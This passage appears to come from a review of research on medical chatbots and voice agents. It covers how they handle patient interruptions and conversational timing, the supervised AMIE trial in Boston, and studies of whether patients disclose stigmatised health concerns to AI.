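Whether the patient apologised for interrupting sometimes mattered more. When the patient began with "Sorry to interrupt", the rate at which Gemini failed to ask about redness fell from 67% to zero, while GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60% to 77%. Clinics can't rely on patients to apologise, and Ellis and colleagues suggest that these failures may affect patients who interrupt out of anxiety more than others.

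They propose keeping a checklist outside the LLM. An interrupted item would stay open until the agent had covered it, and the agent would return to any open items before ending the call. They have not tested this, and the agent would have to return to an item without annoying the patient. *IHBench* (2026), which tests voice agents in structured workflows such as insurance claims, requires the agent to take in a correction and resume at the right step without repeating what the user has already heard.

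### How often patients cut in

Ellis and colleagues also reviewed 35 cataract follow-up calls made by a voice agent in use. Twenty contained at least one overlap while the agent was taking a history, answering questions or summarising. The 27 overlaps were distributed as follows:

| What the agent was doing | Competitive | Recognitional | Transitional | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | 1 | 7 | 14 | 22 |
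| Answering questions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarising | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Any of these | 3 | 7 | 17 | 27 |

Every model failed to handle a competitive interruption of an answer, which occurred once in the calls. With so few calls, the true frequency could be anywhere from under 1% to about 15% of calls. None of the four cells covers the most common situation, a transitional overlap during history-taking. The cells correspond to only 10 of the 27 overlaps, so the failure rates and the counts can't be combined to estimate how many patients miss advice.

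Four of the six authors work for Ufonia, a vendor of clinical voice agents. The company could benefit from attention to a problem it hopes to solve, although the results are not favorable to the technology. The researchers tested fast models with reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might recover better. They also ran the trials entirely in text, with no tone of voice to show whether a patient was worried or impatient.

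### How researchers score full-duplex models

A voice agent has to handle interruptions and also decide what a silence means. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DuplexSLA* that a detector based on sound energy can't distinguish a hesitation from the end of a turn, or a brief "mm-hm" from a real interruption. Full-duplex models can learn these distinctions.

The usual test of spoken timing is Full-Duplex-Bench. Its first version has 727 audio clips (*DiffuPlex*, 2026), and the main measure is the take-over rate, the share of clips in which the model takes the turn.

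| What happens in the clip | Clips | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| The user pauses but has not finished | 353 | Stay quiet |
| The user talks at a point that invites a backchannel | 55 | Give a short signal without taking the turn |
| The user finishes | 119 | Take the turn promptly |
| The user interrupts | 200 | Respond to the interruption promptly |

A later version adds clips in which the user says "mm-hm" while the model is talking, speaks to someone else in the room or has voices in the background. It also records whether the model responds to the overlap or resumes what it was saying, according to *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* (2025). None of this shows whether the model still gave all its safety advice after an interruption.

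Some systems now do very well on these tests. *HiThink Turn* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.933 for a cascaded system, with an average response delay of 0.625 seconds. A system can therefore handle such clips without being a single full-duplex model.

Shamsaie and Modarressi got a much less favourable result by changing the scoring. Full-Duplex-Bench credits a reply that comes within a fixed window. They instead compared each system's timing with what people do when a speaker wants an answer, is thinking or has asked a rhetorical question. On a scale from 0 to 1, humans scored 0.86 and the best of eleven systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47. The new scores also had a correlation of 0.81 with human judgements, compared with 0.46 for the fixed-window scores.

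The systems' main fault was answering too quickly. People answered within a second in 78% of cases when the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 12% when the question called for reflection. Moshi, an early open full-duplex model, answered that fast at least 95% of the time in both situations. The systems were also poor at backchannels, the brief signals that show someone is listening. Where a person would have given one lasting about a second, the systems typically talked for 8.4 seconds.

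None of the systems adjusted noticeably to the individual speaker, even when the researchers supplied a profile of that person's habits. Such a system would keep interrupting a patient who always pauses for a long time before answering. The best system also scored 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, whereas the human scores hardly varied between groups.

### A counselling model that never said "mm-hm"

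A model that waits for a person to finish may give no sign that it is listening. In *CounselPlex*, Kim, Godiva and Ro (2026) built a full-duplex model for emotional support that was meant to remember the problem behind a person's distress. They built it from PersonaPlex, an open model based on Moshi. After half a second of silence, the model decides whether to note the problem in a few words, and the software feeds the note back to it when the person next speaks. In one test conversation, a person who had mentioned trauma eight turns earlier said they felt "constantly on edge". CounselPlex connected this feeling to the trauma, while a version without the notes offered mindfulness techniques.

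CounselPlex started speaking in 21% of natural pauses, compared with 66% for PersonaPlex, and still replied in 99% of clips where the user had finished. It was slower, with a delay of about one second, and produced no backchannels such as "mm-hm". The researchers made its training speech from written conversations, which contain no such overlapping responses.

They then trained another version with a synthetic "mm-hmm" inserted into about half of the listening periods. This version gave backchannels but also began talking over the user, and its take-over rate in the backchannel clips rose from zero to 98%. Its delay at the end of the user's turn fell to zero because it was already speaking. An LLM's rating of its replies to interruptions dropped from 3.07 to 1.61 out of 5. Inserting the signals at random may have taught the model that it could speak at any time, rather than when a listener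 would.

The evidence that CounselPlex gives better support is limited. An LLM judge rated its replies at 2.69 out of 5, compared with 2.46 for a version trained on the same conversations without the notes. Five people compared 20 pairs of replies and preferred CounselPlex in 61% of the judgements that were not ties, but this result was not statistically conclusive. The notes could also go wrong. In one conversation the model wrongly recorded a breakup and kept referring to "your relationship". In another it returned to a quarrel with a sister after 16 turns, but asked for details the person had already given. Kim and colleagues did not test CounselPlex with people seeking counselling.

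### Timing backchannels with a separate module

A model can give backchannels without talking over the user. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models* (September 2026), Züfle, Polák and colleagues added a small module that reads the model's internal state and estimates, moment by moment, whether a backchannel should begin. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software makes the model produce one. Developers can adjust the threshold to change how often this happens.

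A test of the module's timing used 35 short clips of real conversations, each with one backchannel. It compared the original clips with versions in which the backchannel was placed by the module or at random. Raters scored the appropriateness of the human timing at 4.34 out of 5, the module's at 4.37 and the random timing at 3.77. The difference between the human and module scores was not significant.

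This is good evidence that software can find a suitable moment for a backchannel, but the raters were listening to other people's conversations, not talking to the model themselves. The random version's fairly high score also suggests that a badly placed "yeah" doesn't bother an outside listener much, though it might bother someone describing an assault.

The effect on pauses depended on the underlying model. With the threshold set to match the human rate of backchannels, the rate at which PersonaPlex took over during natural pauses rose from 44% to 63%, while the rate for F-Actor, a smaller model, stayed at 30%. Züfle and colleagues measured 44% for the original PersonaPlex, well below the 66% that Kim and colleagues measured, so results should be compared only within each paper.

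### Speaking up without being asked

A good listener sometimes has to interrupt, as a doctor may when a patient mentions taking double the prescribed dose and carries on talking. Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, tested whether speech models interrupt, using 40 monologues on everyday topics. They changed one sentence in each so that the speaker asked the model a question, stated something false, described an imminent danger or said something neutral. They also shortened the pauses between words so that a model could not wait for a gap.

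PersonaPlex began speaking after 10% of neutral sentences, 34% of direct questions, 16% of dangers and 7% of false statements. When the speaker fell silent for 1.5 seconds after a neutral sentence, PersonaPlex spoke 83% of the time. Across the five families of models tested, questions and silence triggered speech much more reliably than danger or falsehood, though some models spoke only after silence and one talked almost continuously.

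Inviting the model to interrupt made little difference. When the speaker began by asking it to interrupt if anything sounded unsafe, PersonaPlex spoke after 7% of dangers and 6% of neutral sentences. The researchers then left ten seconds of silence after the key sentence. PersonaPlex nearly always replied, but only 7% of its replies to a danger contained a warning or a safer alternative, and only 15% of its replies to a false statement challenged it. Moshi's figures were 4% and 14%. An LLM graded the replies.

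Besides failing to interrupt, the models rarely gave the right response even when they had the turn. They were research models tested on non-medical monologues in synthetic speech. A clinical agent with a stronger LLM might do better, but a good score for prompt turn-taking would not show that it could give the right response.

### Quick replies and careful ones

Voice agents also have to trade speed against careful reasoning. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) found that voice models that began answering within 1.5 seconds solved about 10% of a set of difficult reasoning problems, compared with about 54% for the best text model. Pairing a voice interface with a strong text model improved the answers, but they were still worse than the same model's written answers.

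How far voice agents trail text models depends on which text model they are compared with. In *τ-Voice* (2026), a test of practical tasks outside medicine, GPT-5 succeeded 85% of the time in text, and the best voice agent succeeded 51% of the time with clean audio. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason at length before answering, succeeded 54% of the time, so much of the loss may come from skipping that reasoning, and less from using speech. With background noise, varied accents and more natural turn-taking, the best voice agent's success rate fell to 38%, which is closer to what a patient calling from a busy home might get.

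A slightly slower reply does not necessarily make the timing worse. Shamsaie and Modarressi tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and found a typical delay of 0.31 seconds with minimal reasoning and 0.74 seconds with high reasoning. Under fixed-window scoring, the faster setting ranked first and the slower one seventh. When the scoring considered what the speaker wanted, the slower setting scored slightly higher (0.46 against 0.44).

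Designers are also trying to hide the delay. AMIE (Video) has one agent talk while others reason, and *LTS-VoiceAgent* (2026) describes a system that begins reasoning while the user is still speaking. Starting early is risky because the speaker may then take something back, so the system's tests include speech full of hesitations and self-corrections. Patients often hesitate and correct themselves when a subject is hard to raise.

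### Whether better timing helps a distressed patient

All these tests compare systems with human behaviour or with a rule for good timing. They do not show whether better timing makes patients feel heard or disclose more, and the experiments that come closest to testing this give mixed results.

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, had 36 young adults talk about stressful experiences with an animated avatar that ran on GPT-4o-mini. Each participant met three versions: one that stayed still while listening, one that nodded, and one that nodded and said "mhm". Ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement did not differ significantly between the versions. Fourteen participants preferred the nodding avatar, 12 the still one and eight the one that also said "mhm". Some found the sound reassuring, but one participant "felt like I was constantly getting cut off".

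The avatar gave its signals about every seven seconds, with some random variation, regardless of what the person was saying. Züfle and colleagues' raters gave lower scores to similar random timing, so the result is weak evidence against well-timed backchannels. It suggests that poorly timed ones are not worth adding.

Pauses have produced a more encouraging result, though in typed chat. *Hear You in Silence* (2026), by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, compared a chatbot that varied its pauses to suit the message with one that replied as soon as it could, with 25 people using each. The first chatbot might wait several seconds after a painful message but answer a practical question at once. Its users disclosed more deeply, by measures such as how many emotional words they used and how much they wrote. They also rated it a better listener when discussing careers, but not when discussing relationships,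 where we might expect patience to matter more.

The pauses may not explain the whole effect, because the first chatbot also had different instructions, displayed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" and sometimes suggested a breathing exercise. Participants were playing a role based on a story they had just read, so a longer message did not necessarily reveal anything private.

Neither experiment involved patients or tested well-timed spoken responses. It is still unknown whether patients would mention symptoms or fears they might otherwise leave out if a voice agent waited through their hesitations or said "mm-hm" at the right moment.

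## Real patients in clinics and health services

A few health services have let chatbots talk to patients seeking care for their own health problems. The walk-in clinic study near Toronto was a small example. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger one, which ran from April to November 2025 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. It used AMIE, the Google system that earlier studies tested with actors. The preprint appeared in March 2026, and *The Lancet* published the study that October.

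### How the Boston study worked

The patients had booked an urgent care visit, which at this clinic means a prompt appointment for a new problem that is not an emergency. Up to five days beforehand, they had a typed chat with AMIE from their own computers. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. Like the first version, it kept track of possible diagnoses and missing facts as it went. The software took each conversation through five phases, with separate instructions for each:

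1. **Intake:** AMIE establishes rapport and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking:** it chooses its questions according to the diagnoses it is considering and the facts it lacks.
3. **Diagnostic validation:** it asks questions that could separate the remaining possibilities, then summarises what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. **Delivering the assessment:** it names possible diagnoses and next steps, as matters for the patient to discuss with a clinician.
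5. **Wrap-up:** it checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat. Sometimes it revises its assessment.

This order guards against two faults that other chatbots had shown, answering too early and leaving the user's meaning unchecked.

A physician watched every chat live, over a video call on which the patient shared their screen. Patients knew about this supervisor but could not see or hear them during the chat. Afterwards the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, dealt with any concerns and corrected AMIE's errors. The clinician at the appointment was always someone else, and was meant to receive the transcript and a summary in advance.

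Of the 114 patients who began a chat, 100 finished. Seven dropped out because of technical problems on their side or departures from the protocol, five because the system failed, and two because their complaint turned out to be excluded from the study. Two of the 100 then missed their appointment, which left 98 for the analysis.

### What zero safety stops can show

The supervisors were to stop a chat if the patient asked them to, or if they saw immediate danger to the patient or someone else, significant distress caused by the chat, or potential for clinical harm. They did not stop any of the 100 chats.

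With so few chats, this result is compatible with a fair number of stops in wider use. If each chat has a probability *p* of needing a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The true rate of stops could therefore be as high as about 3%, which would be about 43 of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. A study of this size would probably miss rarer dangers. If one chat in a thousand needed stopping, 100 chats would pass without a stop nine times out of ten. Lowering the upper bound to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 chats with no stops.

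The preprint also mentions three chats that needed correction but didn't meet the criteria for a stop. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. In another, the supervisor provided safety-netting by explaining when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

The published version has a higher count. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that AMIE made something up in one conversation and added clinical information in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", or up to one chat in 16. That figure is more informative than the zero to anyone thinking of using such a system without a doctor watching.

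A doctor later rated another aspect of AMIE's behaviour as "somewhat harmful". According to Hits Radio, AMIE had made the patient anxious by listing cancer as a possible diagnosis. The supervisor had not stopped the chat. The anxiety may have been too mild to meet the criterion or started later, but fear is also easy to miss in a typed chat.

All these results came from consultations with live supervision. The president of the Royal College of GPs, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the approach would be without it. The researchers agree that their evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that patients who knew a doctor was watching may have been less likely to challenge AMIE, for instance with something they had read online. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies beforehand,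 and nobody in the study had to go to an emergency department, so AMIE's handling of a real emergency remains untested.

### The complaints the study left out

For sensitive conversations, the study's most important limitation is its exclusions. The hospital's ethics board did not allow the researchers to include patients known to be pregnant. The researchers also excluded mental health complaints, because nobody had validated AMIE for these in the earlier simulations.

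Two patients passed the screening but had to leave the study mid-chat, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other for a reason related to mental health. In both cases, the recorded reason for the visit was not what the patient really wanted to discuss, as with the man in the invented example who came about tiredness and then mentioned blood.

The mismatch could arise because patients don't want to tell a receptionist about a pregnancy or a low mood, because they give the easiest of several reasons, or because the clinic records the reason badly. Two such cases among 114 chats is 1.8%, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 6%. The real figure for hidden concerns is probably higher, since these two were noticed only because they broke a rule. Someone who had booked about a rash but wanted to ask about a sexually transmitted infection could have stayed in the study without being counted.

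These cases show that patients can disclose a hidden concern in a typed chat with an AI, even when a doctor is watching. The patients might have told the clinician the same thing at the appointment, so the cases don't show that they found AMIE easier to tell than a person. The cases also don't show how well AMIE would have handled the rest of the conversation, which a patient in that position would most need to know.

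The participants were also unusual in being volunteers, paid $25 for the chat and later $50 because recruitment was slow. Each had a single main complaint, spoke English as a first language and used the clinic's online portal. They needed a laptop or desktop computer so the supervisor could see the screen. About half were under 50, whereas more than half of the clinic's urgent care visits were by people over 60. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed longer, partly because they typed slowly and partly because they had more conditions and medicines to describe. The results may therefore be too optimistic about patients who would find it hardest to type out their history.

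### How patients and doctors judged the chats

Eight physicians rated the transcripts, and three assessed each one. On every criterion, they rated most of the 98 conversations favourably and at most three as borderline. Their few unfavourable ratings were for gaps in the history, mainly family history (four cases) and past illnesses (two). All eight were coauthors of the paper, but none rated a chat they had supervised.

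Patients were also positive, especially about AMIE's politeness, listening and explanations. But they gave lower ratings than the physicians on all four PACES questions that both groups answered, which covered empathy, understanding the patient's concerns, addressing them and looking after the patient's welfare. Participants had likewise rated the empathy of AMIE (Video) lower than observers did.

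The patients also tended to give lower ratings than actors did in earlier studies, and Brodeur and colleagues, like Shah and colleagues, think simulation may be the reason. The comparison is rough because the AMIE versions and the tasks differed. In Boston, for example, AMIE had instructions to leave treatment decisions to the clinician, and many patients marked the questions about treatment as not applicable.

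Trust was the weakest area. Fewer than half of the patients felt that AMIE would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. Unfavourable answers stayed below 10% on every question in that questionnaire, so few patients actively distrusted AMIE, and most would have been happy to use it again. But a patient who is neutral about confidentiality might describe a sore throat freely and leave out an abortion. The doubts were also reasonable, because a physician was reading along and another clinician would get the transcript.

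### Whether the chat improved attitudes to AI

Patients filled in the General Attitudes towards AI Scale before the chat, after it and after their appointment. The scale covers how useful people think AI is and how much it worries them. Attitudes improved significantly on both measures after the chat and stayed at the new level after the appointment.

In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), who work for Google and helped lead the research, describe this as an increase in patients' trust in AI. That description is too generous, because the scale covers AI in general and the questions directly about trusting AMIE had the least favourable results. A person can find AI more useful than expected and still not want to share private information with it.

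AMIE may not have caused the whole improvement. Patients answered the second survey after the supervising doctor had talked to them for about ten minutes. Talking to a helpful doctor, or simply answering the same questions twice, could explain some of the change. A comparison group could have separated these effects.

Many of the 20 patients interviewed had started out sceptical and became more positive as the chat went on. They often called AMIE empathetic and human-like, and said that its plain language made them feel understood. Some contrasted this with the intimidation or pressure they often felt in clinical settings. They also worried about data privacy and how AMIE would handle complex or high-risk problems, and they wanted it limited to primary care questions. Four fifths of those interviewed were women. The main reasons for taking part were curiosity about the technology and a wish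 to prepare for a short appointment, so people with little interest in either are probably missing from the sample.

### Slow replies and a change of model

After 50 chats, AMIE's replies had become considerably slower because the research computers could not keep up. The researchers reduced the delay by replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster but less capable model, and expected only a minimal loss of quality.

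Delay can evidently become a problem even in typed chat. Because of the switch, the overall ratings combine two models, both older than those used in the video system that Palepu and Schaekermann described.

### When more answers did not help

Because AMIE updated its list of diagnoses during the chat, the researchers could examine how much each answer improved the list. They compared its lists with the final diagnosis, which three physicians had established from the patient's records eight weeks after the appointment. AMIE's final list of up to seven possibilities contained that diagnosis in 90% of cases and put it first in 56%.

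After the first turn, AMIE's list was already much more accurate in the successful conversations than in the unsuccessful ones. As the patient said more, the list improved only in the successful conversations, but AMIE's confidence rose in both.

Brodeur and colleagues compare this to premature closure, a common error in which a doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering others. It also resembles the way the models in Laban and colleagues' tests held on to their early mistakes. A less worrying explanation for some of the cases is that conversation alone could not have identified a condition that needed a scan or a blood test. The finding is also tentative because an LLM graded the lists. Still, it suggests that good follow-up questions are not enough if the answers don't change the assessment.

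### What happened at the appointment

A chatbot that takes the history beforehand could also change the conversation between patient and clinician. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 appointments, and in 16 of those they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful for preparing in 33 and unhelpful in four. In 57%, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

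The researchers also interviewed the ten clinicians who had seen the most study patients. They said they spent less of the appointment collecting facts and more of it checking and discussing them. They also said that patients arrived with a clearer account of their problem and that rapport came more quickly. Several compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student. Some disliked getting the transcript outside their normal preparation time, because they had to review the same patient more than once. The supervisors warned that clinicians might settle too early on a diagnosis that AMIE had suggested.

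*Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), Google's announcement of the *Lancet* publication, presents the hopeful side of this. The interviews support the claim that AI "could" improve these relationships. But the study had no appointments without AMIE for comparison, so it could not measure any benefit over the clinic's usual way of working, as Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam had acknowledged in March. The clinicians interviewed were also recalling patients who had volunteered to prepare. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study.

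The comparison of AMIE's diagnoses with the clinicians' has a similar weakness. Physicians who did not know which was which rated the diagnoses about equal in quality and the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. But the clinicians could read AMIE's transcript and examine the patient, so the two consultations were not independent.

### Mo, a chatbot in a French advice service

An older experiment did have a comparison group. In 2024 the French health insurer Alan added an LLM chatbot called Mo to the chat service where its members ask doctors for advice. *Conversational Medical AI: Ready for Practice* (Lizée and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomised experiment on that service, with 926 cases.

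| Rated by patients | With Mo | Usual service |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of information (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 |
| Overall satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small, and the usual service already scored close to the maximum. Trust and perceived empathy were about the same with and without Mo. Patients had to agree to talk to Mo, so they knew it was an AI, and the label experiments might have led one to expect worse results. But patients who disliked the idea could refuse, and about a fifth of those who responded to the offer did.

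Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician had to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. The experiment therefore compared a service staffed by doctors with one in which doctors checked a chatbot. Patients who trusted both services equally may have been trusting Alan and its doctors, and might feel differently about the same replies from an unsupervised chatbot. As with AMIE, the result applies to the chatbot and its supervision together.

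### Newer trials

Brodeur and colleagues also cite research in which patients gave their history to an LLM before seeing a specialist. The consultations became more efficient, and care seemed better coordinated. In a sensitive consultation, the doctor could use the saved time to ask what else is on the patient's mind, but the patient may lose that chance to speak if the appointment just ends sooner.

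In *PCP-Bot*, Rao, Chen and colleagues describe a feasibility study of a voice chatbot that interviews primary care patients before their visits. They propose it as a more flexible alternative to the forms that many clinics use. Speaking would help the slow typists whom the Boston supervisors noticed, but it would also expose patients to the badly timed replies and lost advice seen in laboratory tests of voice agents.

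A nationwide randomized study by Google and Included Health, an American company that provides care remotely, is best placed to fill the gaps left by the Boston trial. Google has announced the study's launch, and Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* argues that conversational AI should meet standards of evidence similar to those for other medical interventions. If both groups get similar attention from human staff, random assignment would show whether the AI improves patients' attitudes and experiences. How much the study shows about sensitive subjects will depend on whether it admits patients with the complaints that the Boston trial excluded, and on whether the researchers record when a patient raises something other than the reason for the booking.

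## Stigmatised and private subjects: disclosure, comfort and trust

The most careful tests of medical chatbots, the Boston trial and Google's simulations, left out many of the complaints that patients find hardest to raise. They therefore provide little evidence about how chatbots handle these complaints.

People already ask chatbots about their health. In *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines*, Mendel, Singh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,002 Americans in February 2024 and found that 32% had used an LLM for a health question and 96% had used a search engine. The participants came from a paid online panel whose members tend to be at ease with technology, so the 32% may be too high for the general public. In *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026) cite estimates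 that 22% of American adults occasionally use chatbots for healthcare, rising to 32% of those under 30, and that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. These figures cover all kinds of health questions, so they don't show how many people ask a chatbot something they would be ashamed to ask a doctor.

According to one of two competing accounts, people confide more in a machine because it removes the fear of judgement. This account draws on the online disinhibition effect, the tendency to say things online that one would hold back in person. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* lists several causes of this effect, including anonymity, invisibility and the delay before anyone reacts. For example, a patient who types something embarrassing to a chatbot doesn't have to see a doctor's reaction.

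The other account is that people hold back from a machine because they doubt that what they say will stay private, or that anyone cares about them. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an influential model of intimacy, in which sharing something personal creates closeness if the response makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for. Someone who expects no care from a chatbot has less reason to confide in it.

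Both accounts can be true of the same person. A man with symptoms of a sexually transmitted infection may not be embarrassed to describe them to a chatbot, but still worry about who will read the chat.

### Virtual interviewers before LLMs

The idea that people are more honest with machines predates chatbots. *It's Only a Computer*, a 2014 conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, cites a 1996 meta-analysis which found that people disclosed more on computer forms than by traditional methods, especially about anything illegal, unethical or stigmatised. The paper also describes a survey method in which the interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though they know someone will read the answer later. The belief that somebody is judging them at that moment seems to be what inhibits them.

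To test this belief, the researchers recruited 239 adults to talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. It asked about topics such as sleep, nodded, and sometimes said it was sorry to hear something. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in the next room was operating it and could see and hear them. Whether a program or a hidden person actually controlled it did not depend on what participants had been told.

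The analysis included 154 participants after exclusions, mainly of people who did not believe what they had been told. Those who believed a computer controlled the interviewer reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire) and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a computer or a person actually controlled the interviewer had no effect on either measure. One participant who had heard about the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The paper reports the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its test statistic implies only about half that.

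Fear of judgement is not the same as disclosure, but *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) reports that, in a 2014 journal article by the same team, participants who believed they were talking to a computer also revealed more personal details. However, the comparison group wasn't talking to a clinician. They thought a stranger was watching them through a cartoon-like figure, which may be more uncomfortable than an ordinary consultation.

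Lucas and colleagues then tried a virtual interviewer with 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan. The analysis covered 24 of them. Each answered three questions about symptoms of post-traumatic stress, such as nightmares and being constantly on guard. They answered on the official form (which goes into their military record), on an anonymous version, and aloud to the virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. A larger second study found a similar effect that fell short of statistical significance.

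The difference from the anonymous form suggests that a friendly interviewer encourages disclosure beyond the effect of anonymity. However, the anonymous form always came before the interview, and the interviewer worded the questions slightly differently and asked them after some easy conversation. Nobody compared the interviewer with a human clinician. Anonymity alone can greatly increase disclosure. In an earlier study that Lucas and colleagues cite, soldiers who filled in the same checklist anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as the standard screening found.

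The benefit of a virtual interviewer may also fade with repeated use. Gratch and colleagues mention research in which people who met a virtual human repeatedly became more concerned with making a good impression, while people who used a text system became less concerned. Perhaps people begin to see an animated figure as somebody whose opinion matters.

In a Wizard of Oz study by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), which Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, participants talked to a person about either something that was troubling them or their schedule for the day. Some believed that the person was a chatbot. They disclosed just as much as those who knew they were talking to a person, and talking about their feelings did them as much good. The study shows that people can confide in what they believe is a machine when its replies are as good as a human's. Chatbots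 could not write such replies in 2018, as Ho points out, but LLMs have since come much closer.

### Less fear of judgement, but less trust

A later experiment supports parts of both accounts. In *Digital Confessions* (2024), 286 people interacted with a chatbot or a human whose replies showed either high or low empathy. They feared judgement less with the chatbot and trusted the human more. They rated their disclosures as equally intimate with both.

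The two effects may have cancelled each other out. But only perceived anonymity directly affected how intimate the disclosures were, so fear and trust may matter less than either explanation implies. Participants also rated the intimacy of their own disclosures, and they may have had different ideas of what counts as intimate.

Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, reports another experiment, in which 22 adults talked to two identical scripted chatbots about their health, work, social life and goals. The researchers introduced one as "Chatbot D12" and the other as Sam, a human research assistant. Participants wrote longer answers to Sam and found the conversation more comforting, although most suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. However, their answers to D12 were more emotional, so word count is an imperfect measure of openness.

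Guy Laban, one of the researchers, told Dolan that in earlier work people had also disclosed more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. His earlier research includes *Tell me more! Assessing interactions with social robots from speech* (Laban, George and colleagues, 2020), which compared a person, a humanoid robot and a voice assistant. The questions to Sam and D12 were personal but not especially embarrassing, so participants had little to gain from a listener who couldn't judge them.

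### The study behind "least willing to open up"

Reports in 2026 that patients are least willing to open up to medical chatbots come from *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026), an online experiment with 373 adults. Participants imagined a mental health consultation in which they had said they felt cut off from friends and family. They all read the same conversation, which ended with the question "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?"

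One group imagined the conversation face to face with a doctor. Another saw it as a smartphone chat with "Dr. Johnny Doe", and a third as a chat with an AI called "MindGuideBot". Nobody answered the question itself. Participants rated how likely they would be to disclose private mental health information, and how free they felt from constraint. As a check, they also rated how far they agreed that they had chatted with a "machine-based agent", on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings were:

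| Imagined consultation | Chatted with a machine | Free from constraint | Willing to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, face to face | 3.10 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Doctor, by smartphone chat | 5.12 | 4.52 | 4.23 |
| Chatbot | 5.92 | 4.44 | 3.85 |

People were significantly less willing to disclose by smartphone, whether to the chatbot or to the doctor, than to the doctor in person. Part of the gap between the chatbot and the in-person doctor therefore comes from moving the conversation to a screen. Comparing the two smartphone chats best isolates the effect of the chatbot itself, and that difference was not significant (p = 0.15). The abstract's statement that people were less willing to disclose to chatbots "than to humans" is therefore too broad.

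The study may also have underestimated the effect of the machine. Many people who chatted with a doctor by smartphone agreed that they had chatted with a machine, perhaps because they were thinking of the phone. If they instead doubted that the doctor was real, the two smartphone groups were more alike than the researchers intended.

Alsaad and colleagues suggest that people held back because of distrust, worries about privacy and a sense that AI empathy is not genuine. These explanations are plausible, but the study measured none of them. The groups did not differ significantly in how unconstrained they felt, so the study does not support the idea that a chatbot removes the fear of judgement.

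### HIV prevention in South Africa

People who actually used chatbots for sensitive subjects have been much more positive. Govathson, Chetty-Makkan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking barriers*, tested an app called Your Choice with 130 adults in Johannesburg between August 2023 and March 2024. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo for about half of them and Claude Instant for the rest, both old models by late 2026. The app asked about sex, drugs and previous HIV tests to find out whether the person might benefit from PrEP, medication that protects people from HIV infection. It then wrote a summary for a health worker.

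Each participant used the app for 15 minutes on a study phone, under a false name. The researchers encouraged them to be as honest as they could. In the published extracts, users mention multiple partners, sex without condoms and visits to sex workers. When the chatbot asked about previous HIV tests, one user said they had not had any, "because eish am little bit scared". The chatbot replied that this fear was understandable and offered to look at resources that might help.

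The chatbot was less responsive when users wrote in slang. One person mentioned having had "drop", slang for a sexually transmitted infection. The chatbot answered with general remarks about risk and a question about condoms, without asking about the infection. The user then described a rash that sometimes appeared after sex.

The models also handled some myths badly. When a user asked whether people with blood type O are immune to HIV, Claude Instant said that the evidence was "not completely conclusive". GPT-3.5 Turbo told someone that a person with HIV can take PrEP, then added that PrEP is for people who are HIV negative. The app's only medical information was what the models had learned in training, so some of its advice was out of date.

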